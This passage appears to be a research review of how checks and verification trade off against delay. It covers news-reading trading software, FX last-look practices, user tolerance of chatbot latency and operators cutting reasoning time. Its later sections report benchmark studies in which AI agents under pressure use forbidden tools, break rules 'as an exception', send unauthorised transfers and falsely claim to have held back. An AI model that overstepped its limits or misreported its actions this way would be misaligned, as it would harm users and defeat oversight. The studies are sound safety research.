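Waiting can also be expensive. On 9 April, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9% that day. A trader who always waits for official confirmation will miss much of a rise like that.

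### When machines misread the news

Neither episode shows how much of the damage came from software. Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automated trading for the 2013 plunge, while others thought people were mainly responsible. To isolate the effect of machine reading, *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) studies RavenPack, a company whose software reads articles on the Dow Jones news service. Within about 0.3 seconds, the software sends subscribers a rating of how relevant an article is to each company it mentions and whether the news is good or bad.

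RavenPack later improved the software and ran the new version on old articles, which let Von Beschwitz and colleagues find articles that the old version had wrongly marked as highly relevant. A takeover report, for example, may mention the bank that advised on the deal, but the news is unlikely to move the bank's share price much.

After a wrong label, share prices at first moved about as much as they did after a correct one. They began to move back after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read an article and act, and most of the movement had reversed within two minutes. The initial reaction was stronger than for similar articles published before RavenPack's launch in 2009, which suggests that the labels caused it. The evidence for the reversal is weaker, because there were too few such articles for the result to be statistically significant. In the version published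 in 2020, von Beschwitz and colleagues describe the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

Correct labels helped prices adjust sooner. The share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds rose by 1.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a tenth. Trading also became more expensive in those seconds, probably because firms without the service offered worse prices for fear of trading with someone better informed. A firm can withdraw or widen its quote as a holding action, which gives its staff or software time to read the article.

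Subscribers seem to have taken RavenPack's record into account, because prices responded more strongly to its labels in industries where those labels had recently predicted price movements well. These data end in 2012, and current language models read articles far more accurately. But the same approach still makes sense for a firm that trades before checking. It can trade small amounts on fast readings and increase them only where those readings have proved reliable.

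### Fast signals and slow ones

If many traders act on a rough first reading, a slower firm may profit from correcting their mistakes. Dugast and Foucault (2017), in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, model this with two signals. A raw signal is available immediately and is correct with probability θ, but is otherwise pure noise. A processed signal arrives later and reveals whether the raw one was noise.

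A simplified version shows when waiting for the second signal is profitable. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than its current price, and the raw signal points up. If nobody trades on that signal, a trader who waits and finds it correct gains 1 by buying. If the signal turns out to be noise, the trader gains nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore θ.

Now suppose fast traders have already raised the price by θ, the average value of the signal. The trader who waits gains only 1 − θ if it is correct. But if it was noise, the price is too high, and the trader can gain θ by selling. The expected gain is:

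θ × (1 − θ) + (1 − θ) × θ = 2θ(1 − θ)

This is larger than θ only when θ is below one half. Fast traders raise the expected gain of checking from 0.2 to 0.32 for a signal that is right 20% of the time, but reduce it from 0.8 to 0.32 for one that is right 80% of the time.

In the full model, traders also pay for their signals, and the dividing line is somewhat below one half. Above it, cheaper raw signals reduce the demand for careful analysis. Prices then adjust sooner but can end up less accurate, because fewer traders do that analysis. A firm that insists on checking therefore has the best prospects where raw signals are cheap, popular and usually wrong, since most of the profit is gone before the check ends if they are usually right.

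### Who pays while a dealer checks?

A trading firm that checks its own decisions bears the cost of the wait. In currency markets, a dealer can pass this cost to its clients through a practice called "last look". The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) explains that dealers send prices to many clients at once. When a client asks to trade, the dealer checks whether the client has enough credit and the price is still current, then accepts or rejects the request.

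The check protects the dealer from requests that arrive late or that many clients send at once. But the client does not know whether the trade has gone through until the dealer responds. If the dealer rejects it, the client may have to trade elsewhere at a worse price.

Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, gives an example in which an exchange rate typically moves by 1% a day. With daily moves of that size, the value of a $10 million trade would typically change by about $130 in 150 milliseconds and about $50 in 25 milliseconds. A dealer can collect these small sums thousands of times by accepting trades when the price moves in its favour and rejecting them when the price moves against it.

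Barclays abused its last look in this way. According to Steptoe's *NYDFS cracks down on last look*, the bank held each order for a set time and rejected it if the price moved too far. New York's financial regulator accepted that such a hold could protect a dealer from faster traders exploiting stale quotes. But it found that Barclays had used the hold as a general filter against unprofitable orders, and the bank paid a $150 million penalty in 2015. Courthouse News reports that many of the trades Barclays rejected between 2009 and 2014 posed no such threat, and that a managing director told support staff to "avoid mentioning the existence" of the system. According to the Independent, when clients asked about rejected trades, Barclays did not disclose the reason.

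The bank had an incentive to wait too long because the extra time gave it information while its clients bore the risk. It later agreed to reject trades after large price movements in either direction, which removes much of that incentive. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee now considers it contrary to its code of conduct to delay a trade longer than the checks require. It also wants dealers to disclose how long the checks can take and be able to explain each rejection. Britain's financial regulator takes the same view of extra delays, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*.

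Most large dealers have dropped the extra wait. FX Markets' *BNPP, BofA and Nomura ditch last look add-on* reports that BNP Paribas used to apply a 150-millisecond delay and that its checks now typically take up to 25 milliseconds. Most of the old delay evidently wasn't needed for the checks.

Some rejections can benefit clients as a group. In Barzykin's model, the dealer decides immediately, but the price may have moved while the request was on its way. If requests arrive within 100 milliseconds, the dealer has no reason to reject any. With longer delays, the right to reject stale trades lets the dealer offer everyone better prices. The model also includes damage to the dealer's reputation, since clients who are rejected too often send fewer requests.

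An organisation that deploys an AI agent may face the same temptation as Barclays. If it is liable for wrong answers while delay harms its customers, it will tend to check for longer than they would choose.

### Making the check faster

A firm can also redesign a check to take less time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* for META, a trading agent that looks up similar situations from its past trades so that its decisions draw on what happened in them.

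In one version, META compared written descriptions of market conditions, and each search took about 3.1 seconds. In another, it compared lists of numbers, such as recent prices and trading volumes, and each search took about 0.006 seconds. The faster search also led to better predictions of whether the price would rise or fall.

| Investment | Correct predictions, text search | Correct predictions, number search |
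|---|---|---|
| Crude oil futures | 50% | 52% |
| S&P 500 futures | 56% | 64% |
| Nasdaq-100 futures | 60% | 62% |
| Nasdaq-100 fund | 50% | 61% |
| Bitcoin | 50% | 56% |

The written descriptions were too alike to be useful. Their average similarity score was about 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, for every investment, so the search barely separated relevant past trades from irrelevant ones. The numbers gave lower and more varied scores, which made the closest matches easier to identify.

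The smallest gains, of two points, may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues tested META on historical prices, without trading costs or real-time delays. Each price record covered four hours, so saving three seconds makes almost no difference to a decision. The faster search would matter much more to an agent that trades on breaking news, but that agent would also have to wait for its language model to read the results, which the 0.006 seconds does not include.

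## Will users wait for a checked answer?

A person who asks an AI system a question can wait for the answer, leave or ask someone else. An operator deciding how long a check may take therefore needs to know how people react to the delay. They might think less of a slow answer, or take the delay as a sign of care. They might also leave even if the delay doesn't change their opinion of the answer.

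### What people read into a delay

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In one, participants imagined working as sales officers and rated the accuracy of predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read how quickly each prediction had arrived, but did not have to wait for it themselves. On a seven-point scale, they rated a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 and quick ones 3.34. They rated an algorithm's slow predictions 4.69 and quick ones 4.91, a much smaller gap in the opposite direction.

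Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. But about four in five thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm, so the algorithm's apparent effort did not make its predictions seem more accurate. When Efendić and colleagues described a prediction as very difficult because little information was available, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, also found that slowness can make an algorithm seem more accurate.

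Participants rated a fast algorithm higher than a slow one, and the gap widened from 0.44 points to 0.78 over twelve football predictions. In another study, participants picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for each that came true. 63.5% of the time, they chose predictions that had supposedly taken 1 to 3 seconds over those that had supposedly taken 11 to 13.

People may also value a wait if they can see what is happening. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel website that either returned flights instantly or made people wait. While waiting, some people saw only a progress bar, and others saw a changing list of the airlines the site was searching. Everyone got the same flights. When people tried both an instant site and a slow one, their choice between them depended on what the slow one had shown.

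| Wait on the slow site | Chose the slow site if it showed its work | Chose the slow site if it showed a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion, because the appearance of work was enough. Searching 36 sites instead of 3 made no significant difference to how much people valued the service. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew from 10 seconds to 60, with or without the list.

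Showing the work also lowered ratings when the result was poor. On a mock dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service at 2.47 out of 7, against 3.24 from those who got the same match instantly. Users might react similarly to an agent that displays a long check and then abstains, even if abstaining was right.

In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's "thinking" display also commonly interpreted the time it took as a sign of effort. With a chatbot that offered expert advice, they described more trust in its suggestions. But these are self-reports, and people may behave differently when they are free to leave.

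### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied people who were free to leave. Their main source was compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, where visitors ask two chatbots the same question, read the answers side by side and can vote for the better one. The site names the chatbots only afterwards.

From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing answers. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, the site chose at random between replaying a stored answer and having the model write a new one. A new answer appeared as the model wrote it, which typically took 4.3 seconds. The designers meant replays to look the same, but a bug removed the pauses, so a typical replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

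Replayed answers won only 22% of the 474 decisive (non-tied) votes between a replayed answer and a new one, although the designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable. Among answers to the same question, being a replay reduced the chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points.

Differences in wording can't explain this. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, a text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters also described the texts as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when they were replayed.

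Streaming may make an answer look as if more work went into it, or it may simply make the text easier to follow. Either explanation fits the data. The data also don't show that people like waiting, because the comparison is between watching an answer unfold and seeing it all at once.

Many checks need the complete answer, so a system that runs them first cannot stream the text while writing it. If it then shows the whole answer at once, users may judge it as harshly as they judged the replays. It could reveal the checked text gradually, but that would add to the delay. None of these studies tested a long silence followed by a sudden answer, so the combined effect is unknown.

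### Separating the wait from the answer

Slow answers tend to be longer, to address harder questions or to come from models that reason at length, so if people liked them better, the reason could be their content. To isolate the effect of waiting, Chen and colleagues used congestion, the slowdown that occurs when a model's provider is busy.

They first calculated how long each answer took compared with answers of similar length from the same model in the same month. They then measured how slow that model was for other visitors on the same day. If a model was slow for everyone else on Tuesday, a visitor who used it that day probably waited longer too, regardless of the question. They also compared the model with others on the same day to remove the effect of days when the whole site was busy. Visitors did not ask longer questions on congested days, and they were not more experienced, which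 supports the method. However, the models wrote slightly less reasoning on those days, so the method does not perfectly separate the delay from other differences.

In the 324,029 conversations in this part of the study, the typical visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. Slower answers had no detectable advantage in the 80,205 decisive votes. The congestion-based estimate of the effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so a large gain from a longer wait is very unlikely.

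But longer waits did make people less likely to continue. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate from congestion alone is similar but much less certain, because a typical change in congestion lengthened the wait by only about 10%. Most of the drop came from the longest waits.

| Conversations, ranked by how slow they were for their content | Typical wait | Share asking a second question, compared with the fastest tenth |
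|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Within half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

These departures don't appear in the votes. A vote compares two answers, so if both are slow, the delay gives neither an advantage, and the visitor may vote and then leave. An operator that looked only at the votes would conclude that the delay had done no harm.

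Visitors to a comparison site know they are testing models, so Chen and colleagues also analysed 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a website that offered free access in return for users' consent to collect their chats. They again used congestion, but this time compared models in use during the same hour, because people who use a chatbot at busy times may differ from those who use it at quiet times.

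Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. Increasing reply time from a typical 6 seconds to about 18 seconds lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points in the ordinary comparison and 1.8 points in the congestion comparison. Users who continued took almost a fifth longer to send their next message, perhaps because they had turned to something else.

Most of this loss came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, whereas compar:IA's visitors tolerated much longer waits. WildChat's users may have been less patient because they were used to quick replies. The evidence is weaker for newer models. Congestion had a clear effect for GPT-3.5 but no detectable effect for GPT-4 and its successors, and the data end in July 2025.

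Leaving is an imperfect measure of harm, because some people leave once they have what they need. Both datasets also record only completed answers, so they may miss people who gave up earlier. These people are the most important group in an outage, where someone who gives up on the agent may restart a database instead.

### Two, nine and twenty seconds

The best evidence that people reward a delay comes from *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 240 American adults to complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, such as inventing a slogan or commenting on a friend's career plans. They randomly assigned each participant a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then streamed at the same speed for everyone.

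On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The increase from 2 to 9 seconds was statistically significant, but there was no detectable increase from 9 to 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, and the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. The delay did not significantly affect trust or how many prompts people sent.

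Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% thought the AI was deliberating, while 14% suspected a technical fault, even though the system was working and the experiment was calm. One person who waited 20 seconds wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

These results are compatible with those from compar:IA. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas congestion on compar:IA could slow an answer at any point. Users may interpret a pause before an answer as thought, but blame a bad connection when text appears slowly. Participants in the experiment also saw only one speed, while compar:IA's visitors compared two answers on the same screen. And the participants had to finish their tasks to be paid, so their steady use of the chatbot is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed by choice.

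Efendić and colleagues' findings suggest another reason for the mixed results. People may accept that good advice takes time but expect a calculation or a database query to be instant. If so, an agent will get little credit for spending a minute on what looks like a simple lookup, even if that lookup prevents a serious mistake.

### What a check earns

The same model produced the 2-second and 9-second answers in the experiment, and nobody had checked the slower ones more carefully. Users would therefore rate a system that did nothing for seven seconds as highly as one that spent the time verifying. Favourable ratings after a delay are not evidence that a check works, so the operator has to measure errors separately. Tan and colleagues warn that slowing answers to suggest deliberation can deceive users, and that even small artificial delays could be dangerous in healthcare or finance.

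In votes on compar:IA, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 points more often, but taking longer to respond gave no advantage. A check that shortens an answer by removing unsupported claims may therefore make it more accurate but less popular. Stating what the system checked and what it found would at least give readers a better reason to trust the answer than the length of the wait.

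For ordinary users, a check can still be well worth the departures it causes. Suppose a chatbot's answers are wrong 5% of the time, and a check halves the errors but doubles the wait from 20 seconds to 40. Among 1,000 people, the check would prevent 25 wrong answers. At compar:IA's average rate, the longer wait would also lead to the loss of about 13 follow-up questions, and probably fewer, because the loss there was small for waits below about 40 seconds. Votes would not reflect the lost questions, and they would reflect only part of the drop in errors, because people often fail to notice a wrong answer. An operator could measure both effects by tracking error rates and follow-up questions.

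### Professionals with a deadline

This trade-off may be quite different for a doctor or for an engineer during an outage. Tan and colleagues caution that their participants faced no real consequences and may have been more patient than people in time-critical work. Compar:IA's users include many students, and no patient or customer is harmed while they read. The figure of 1.3 points per doubling should not be used to set a time limit in a hospital.

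Surveys of workplace systems can also understate how much delay matters when time is short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that latency was a critical obstacle for only 14.8% of deployed agents and a marginal issue for 59.3%. But developers seem to prefer building agents for work that can wait, so the survey includes few cases where delay would do serious harm. Two teams building voice agents were constantly working to match the speed of human conversation.

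Speech leaves much less time for checking. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened people's impressions of the characters, especially beyond 4 seconds. A spoken "let's see" and a thinking gesture helped significantly, but a loading icon with a sound did not. An emergency dispatcher with a caller on the line would probably tolerate even less delay when asking an agent a question aloud.

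Professionals also have other sources of help. In one of Efendić and colleagues' studies, people were more inclined to disregard an algorithm and consult a colleague if it had been slow to make its prediction. That may waste a few minutes in an office, but during an outage engineers may act on the colleague's guess before the agent has finished. Expertise might make people less sensitive to speed. British participants, who knew more about English football than American participants did, showed a weaker preference for fast predictions, but few of them were experts.

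*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on professionals, from interviews with 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company who regularly used AI agents. The agents' tasks often took minutes, and one person said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found the record of its work hard to follow.

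When users switch to other work while they wait, the delay can be longer than the system's latency. One of the interviewees often failed to notice that an agent had finished, even when trying to watch it. If an agent finishes a diagnosis after six minutes and the engineer reads it after nine, the outage has continued for three more minutes, which measurements of the agent's speed won't include. An operator can find this delay by recording when people open an answer and whether they had already acted by then.

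## Do deadlines and operators' demands make agents skip checks?

An operator can shorten or remove a check for everybody, usually because users dislike waiting or the check is expensive. An agent can also skip a check it was told to make, because a deadline is near or somebody is pressing it. An operator knows when it has shortened or removed a check, but may learn that an agent skipped one only by reading the log after something has gone wrong.

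### Shorter checks by design

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that sent harder questions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Evidently few people had been choosing the slower models themselves.

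In December 2025, OpenAI switched off the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the company's 11 December release note about "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for these users. Their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

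OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The press gave two other reasons. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and The Decoder adds that these models are expensive to run. All three reasons may be true. The reported fall in daily use fits the finding that long waits made compar:IA's visitors less likely to ask a second question.

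OpenAI reduced the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 on 10 January because "users prefer faster responses", and made another small cut to Standard on 3 February, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The January change also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so users who had chosen longer thinking got less than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February. In the notes, OpenAI describes experiments to balance quality against speed but does not report how many seconds the cuts saved or whether errors increased.

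Answers can be just as good with less thinking. Ro and colleagues found that an answer often stays the same after a check. A fast model can also improve until the slow one is no longer needed. In October 2025, OpenAI began using GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model for conversations that showed signs of acute distress, because it had found that Instant now handled them equally well and could reply sooner. If that finding is right, the change left users no worse off.

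The operator's incentives are still a concern. A chatbot company has the opposite incentive to Barclays. It loses users when answers are slow, but the users bear most of the harm from wrong answers they don't notice. The company will therefore tend to check less than users would want if they could see the errors.

The GPT-5.2 defaults are now out of date, but speed still depends on the user's plan and settings. In March 2026, free and Go users could use a small reasoning model, GPT-5.4 mini, by choosing "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) describe September controls that let users choose both a model and its reasoning effort, with options that depend on their plan. In the autumn, OpenAI changed a default for some Plus and Pro users in ChatGPT's Work mode from GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort to GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort.

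ChatGPT also gained an "Answer now" button, which ends the model's thinking and produces an immediate reply. The Decoder advises anyone who wants a good answer to ignore it. That is sensible for a student writing an essay, but an engineer in an outage may need a reply before a colleague restarts the database. The operator could not have known about that deadline when it set the default.

### Agents that are told to hurry

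An agent that skips a check during a task may do so at the worst possible moment, whereas an operator who shortens one at least decides how short it should be. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how twelve models behave when a rule limits how they can complete a task. Each of the 979 scenarios offers two tools that would complete the task, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. In one scenario, the agent needs to read some logs and could escalate its access rights to get them.

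Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, including money, threats to the agent's own future, and time. Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in anything it did. If it does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly intense messages, from senders ranging from automated systems to senior executives. As time pressure increases, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the interval between progress checks shrinks from a month to a second.

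| Model | Used the forbidden tool before any pressure | Used it by the end of the time-pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically before the messages began, but by the end Gemini 2.0 Flash had broken the rule five times as often. An operator who tested them only in calm conditions could not have told them apart. Asking the agents about the rule would not have helped either, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time.

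Time pressure had no more effect than the other kinds of pressure, which produced averages between 42.8% and 49.0%. Agents also did not usually hold out until the deadline was close. Across all six kinds, about 35% of the eventual misuse came before any message and another 23% after the first and mildest one. This suggests that an agent may start cutting corners long before time is short, but it does not prove that a one-hour deadline has less effect than a distant one, because the runs most likely to fail drop out early.

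The greater number of turns may also have caused the increase. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, so by then it had had many more chances to break the rule and had seen the safe tool fail many more times. The messages probably did contribute, since for some models, including GPT-4o, over 90% of the misuse came immediately after one arrived.

When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its description and the warnings unchanged, average misuse under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This is worrying for verify-first policies because engineers are more likely to give a way around a check a name like "fast mode" than an alarming one.

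### When following the rule means missing the deadline

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied more ordinary work. They adapted 1,000 tasks from tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added some medical cases. Each task had explicit rules, and the agents attempted it under low and high pressure. In one task, a traveller had to be in Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Under low pressure, the agent explained that no permitted route would arrive in time. When the request stressed urgency, the agent confirmed that no train would arrive in time, then decided to book a flight "as an exception".

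The researchers measured the share of applicable rules the agent followed at each step and, separately, how often it succeeded. A run counted as a success if the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or gave a justified refusal when the task was impossible.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
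| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o fits this description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does not, because it broke more rules and also succeeded less often. In the explanations they wrote while working, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to acknowledge the rule and then argue that the goal justified breaking it, whereas Qwen3-8B more often seemed to have lost track of the rule.

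High pressure in these tasks combines urgency with high stakes and rules that block the obvious solution, so the results do not isolate the effect of a deadline. In a preliminary test without added urgency, Jiang and Tang made travel-planning tasks longer than fifty steps or had the tools fail occasionally, and the agents still followed fewer rules. Outages tend to involve both long investigations and unreliable tools, even without a deadline.

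Breaking a rule under pressure is sometimes defensible. In one case, people at a remote station ask an agent to open a locked medicine cabinet. The lock requires the doctor's identity, but the doctor is unconscious, a colleague is going into septic shock, and a blizzard will keep rescuers away for 48 hours. The agent refuses at first, then overrides the lock. Jiang and Tang count this as a serious violation, but many people would open the cabinet, and weighing the check against the harm from delay might well support them. However, someone who wanted the drugs for another reason could send exactly the same messages. Whoever writes the rule is better placed than the agent to decide in advance what should happen in an emergency and who can authorise an exception.

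Firmer instructions did not solve the problem. Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 54.5% of the rules by default, 51.1% when the instructions repeated them prominently, and 52.9% when it had to criticise its own plan before acting. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they give no evidence that an agent told to check itself will do so properly when time is short. A separate program that compared the plan with the rules before the agent acted improved results by only 3.2% in early tests.

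Jiang and Tang had somewhat more success with a method they call pressure isolation. One call to the model summarizes the user's messages and tool errors plainly, and a second call plans from the summary alone. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 55.8% of the rules under high pressure, up from 46.8%, though GPT-4o hardly improved. In time-critical work, the summary could leave out capital letters and threats, but it would have to keep the deadline, since an agent needs to know how many minutes it has in order to choose a check that fits.

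### A condition that held

In a more recent experiment, agents did not give way easily on one kind of check, contrary to what those results suggest. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as customer-support agents for invented companies. Simulated customers asked to change the email address on an account, which would let a thief take over the account. The agents were allowed to make the change only if the support console reported that the customer had entered a valid code. Customers who had no valid code claimed authority, cited a source, said that others agreed with them, or repeated the demand.

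Basta and colleagues also gave the same models a knowledge test in which a user disputed the models' correct answers.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Changed an account without valid verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | At most 25% | 0 of 960 conversations each |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | 0 of 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | 0 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% to 81% (range for all three Ministral models) | 0 of 960 |
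| Ministral 3 8B | As above | 12 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 3B | As above | 58 of 672 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave up nearly every correct answer that a user challenged, yet it never changed an account without valid verification. It and the four other models that never did so made the change for at least 98% of customers who had a valid code, so they were not just refusing everybody. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, committed 45 of its 58 violations after customers claimed authority. It gave in to 36% of those customers and to at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Repeating the demand never worked on any model.

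One likely reason for the difference is that the support agent didn't have to make a judgment. A model defending an answer has only its own reasoning, and it may treat a user's confidence as a reason to doubt that reasoning. The support agent could see a line from the console showing whether the code was valid. The customer's job title didn't affect that line, and under the agent's instructions nobody could override it.

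However, a clear rule is not enough by itself. "No flying" is also clear, and agents under pressure broke it. The support agent could instead send a new code or pass the case to a person, whereas the travel agent's only alternative was to fail. The customers also set no deadline, and Basta and colleagues did not vary time pressure, so their results do not show whether the same agents would still follow the rule if a customer said that a thief was emptying the account at that moment. They also tested each model only on scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure, except for Ministral 8B, which failed the initial tests in every scenario.

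Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections. In the knowledge test, Basta and colleagues instructed some models to change an answer only if the evidence for the change held up when rechecked. With this instruction, Llama accepted wrong corrections from users who claimed authority 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also accepted their correct ones only 38% of the time instead of 99%. During an outage, an agent with this instruction might keep a wrong diagnosis even after an experienced engineer had told it the right one.

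Software can enforce a condition like the one on the accounts, as Kiro's access system does when it blocks requests for administrator rights. In the experiment, the rule was only in the agent's instructions, and the tool that changed the address ran whenever the agent called it. If the tool had required a valid code, all of Ministral 3B's attempts would have failed. Such a condition takes almost no time to check, so a deadline is little reason to skip it.

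### Noticing too late

Many reasons to hold back are harder to express as a condition, because the agent has to notice that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a task and a near-copy with one change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as an ambiguous instruction, a failed tool or two conflicting records. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

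The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but correctly held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, passing an average of 28% of those pairs. This is a serious weakness for an agent that investigates outages, where the first readings often contradict each other. None of the eight kinds of problem in the test was a deadline, so agents often fail to stop even when nobody is hurrying them.

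In 19.7% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent neither held back nor raised an objection. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never said that it was declining, so the user heard nothing, just as if it had crashed. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its runs. In 2.6% of runs (115), the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. These cases are rare but may be the most harmful, because the user has been told that nothing happened. They were much more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of runs where the task was to change something.

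In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. They could have avoided this by reading the whole request and looking for a replacement before cancelling. Putting the irreversible step last takes little extra time, and it lets the agent change the outcome even if it discovers a problem late.

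In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and carried on, so more checks would not have prevented them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both noted that a required verification tool was missing but still sent an unauthorised $500 transfer. The models were also no more cautious when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

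Three models tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account. The transfers failed only because the account did not contain enough money.

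## What do people decide while the system is silent?

While an agent checks its answer, the people working with it keep making decisions. Some don't act because they take its silence to mean nothing is wrong. Others act on their own judgement and get the answer after they have already committed to a decision.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people can trust an alarm, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes at a collision warning. Reliance means holding back when it does not, as when a driver looks down at the radio because no warning has sounded. The experiments in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested this distinction.

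Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place and pressed a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group worked without help. Of the other three groups, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave false alarms, and one had an alarm that missed failures. The experimenters told these three groups which kind of error to expect.

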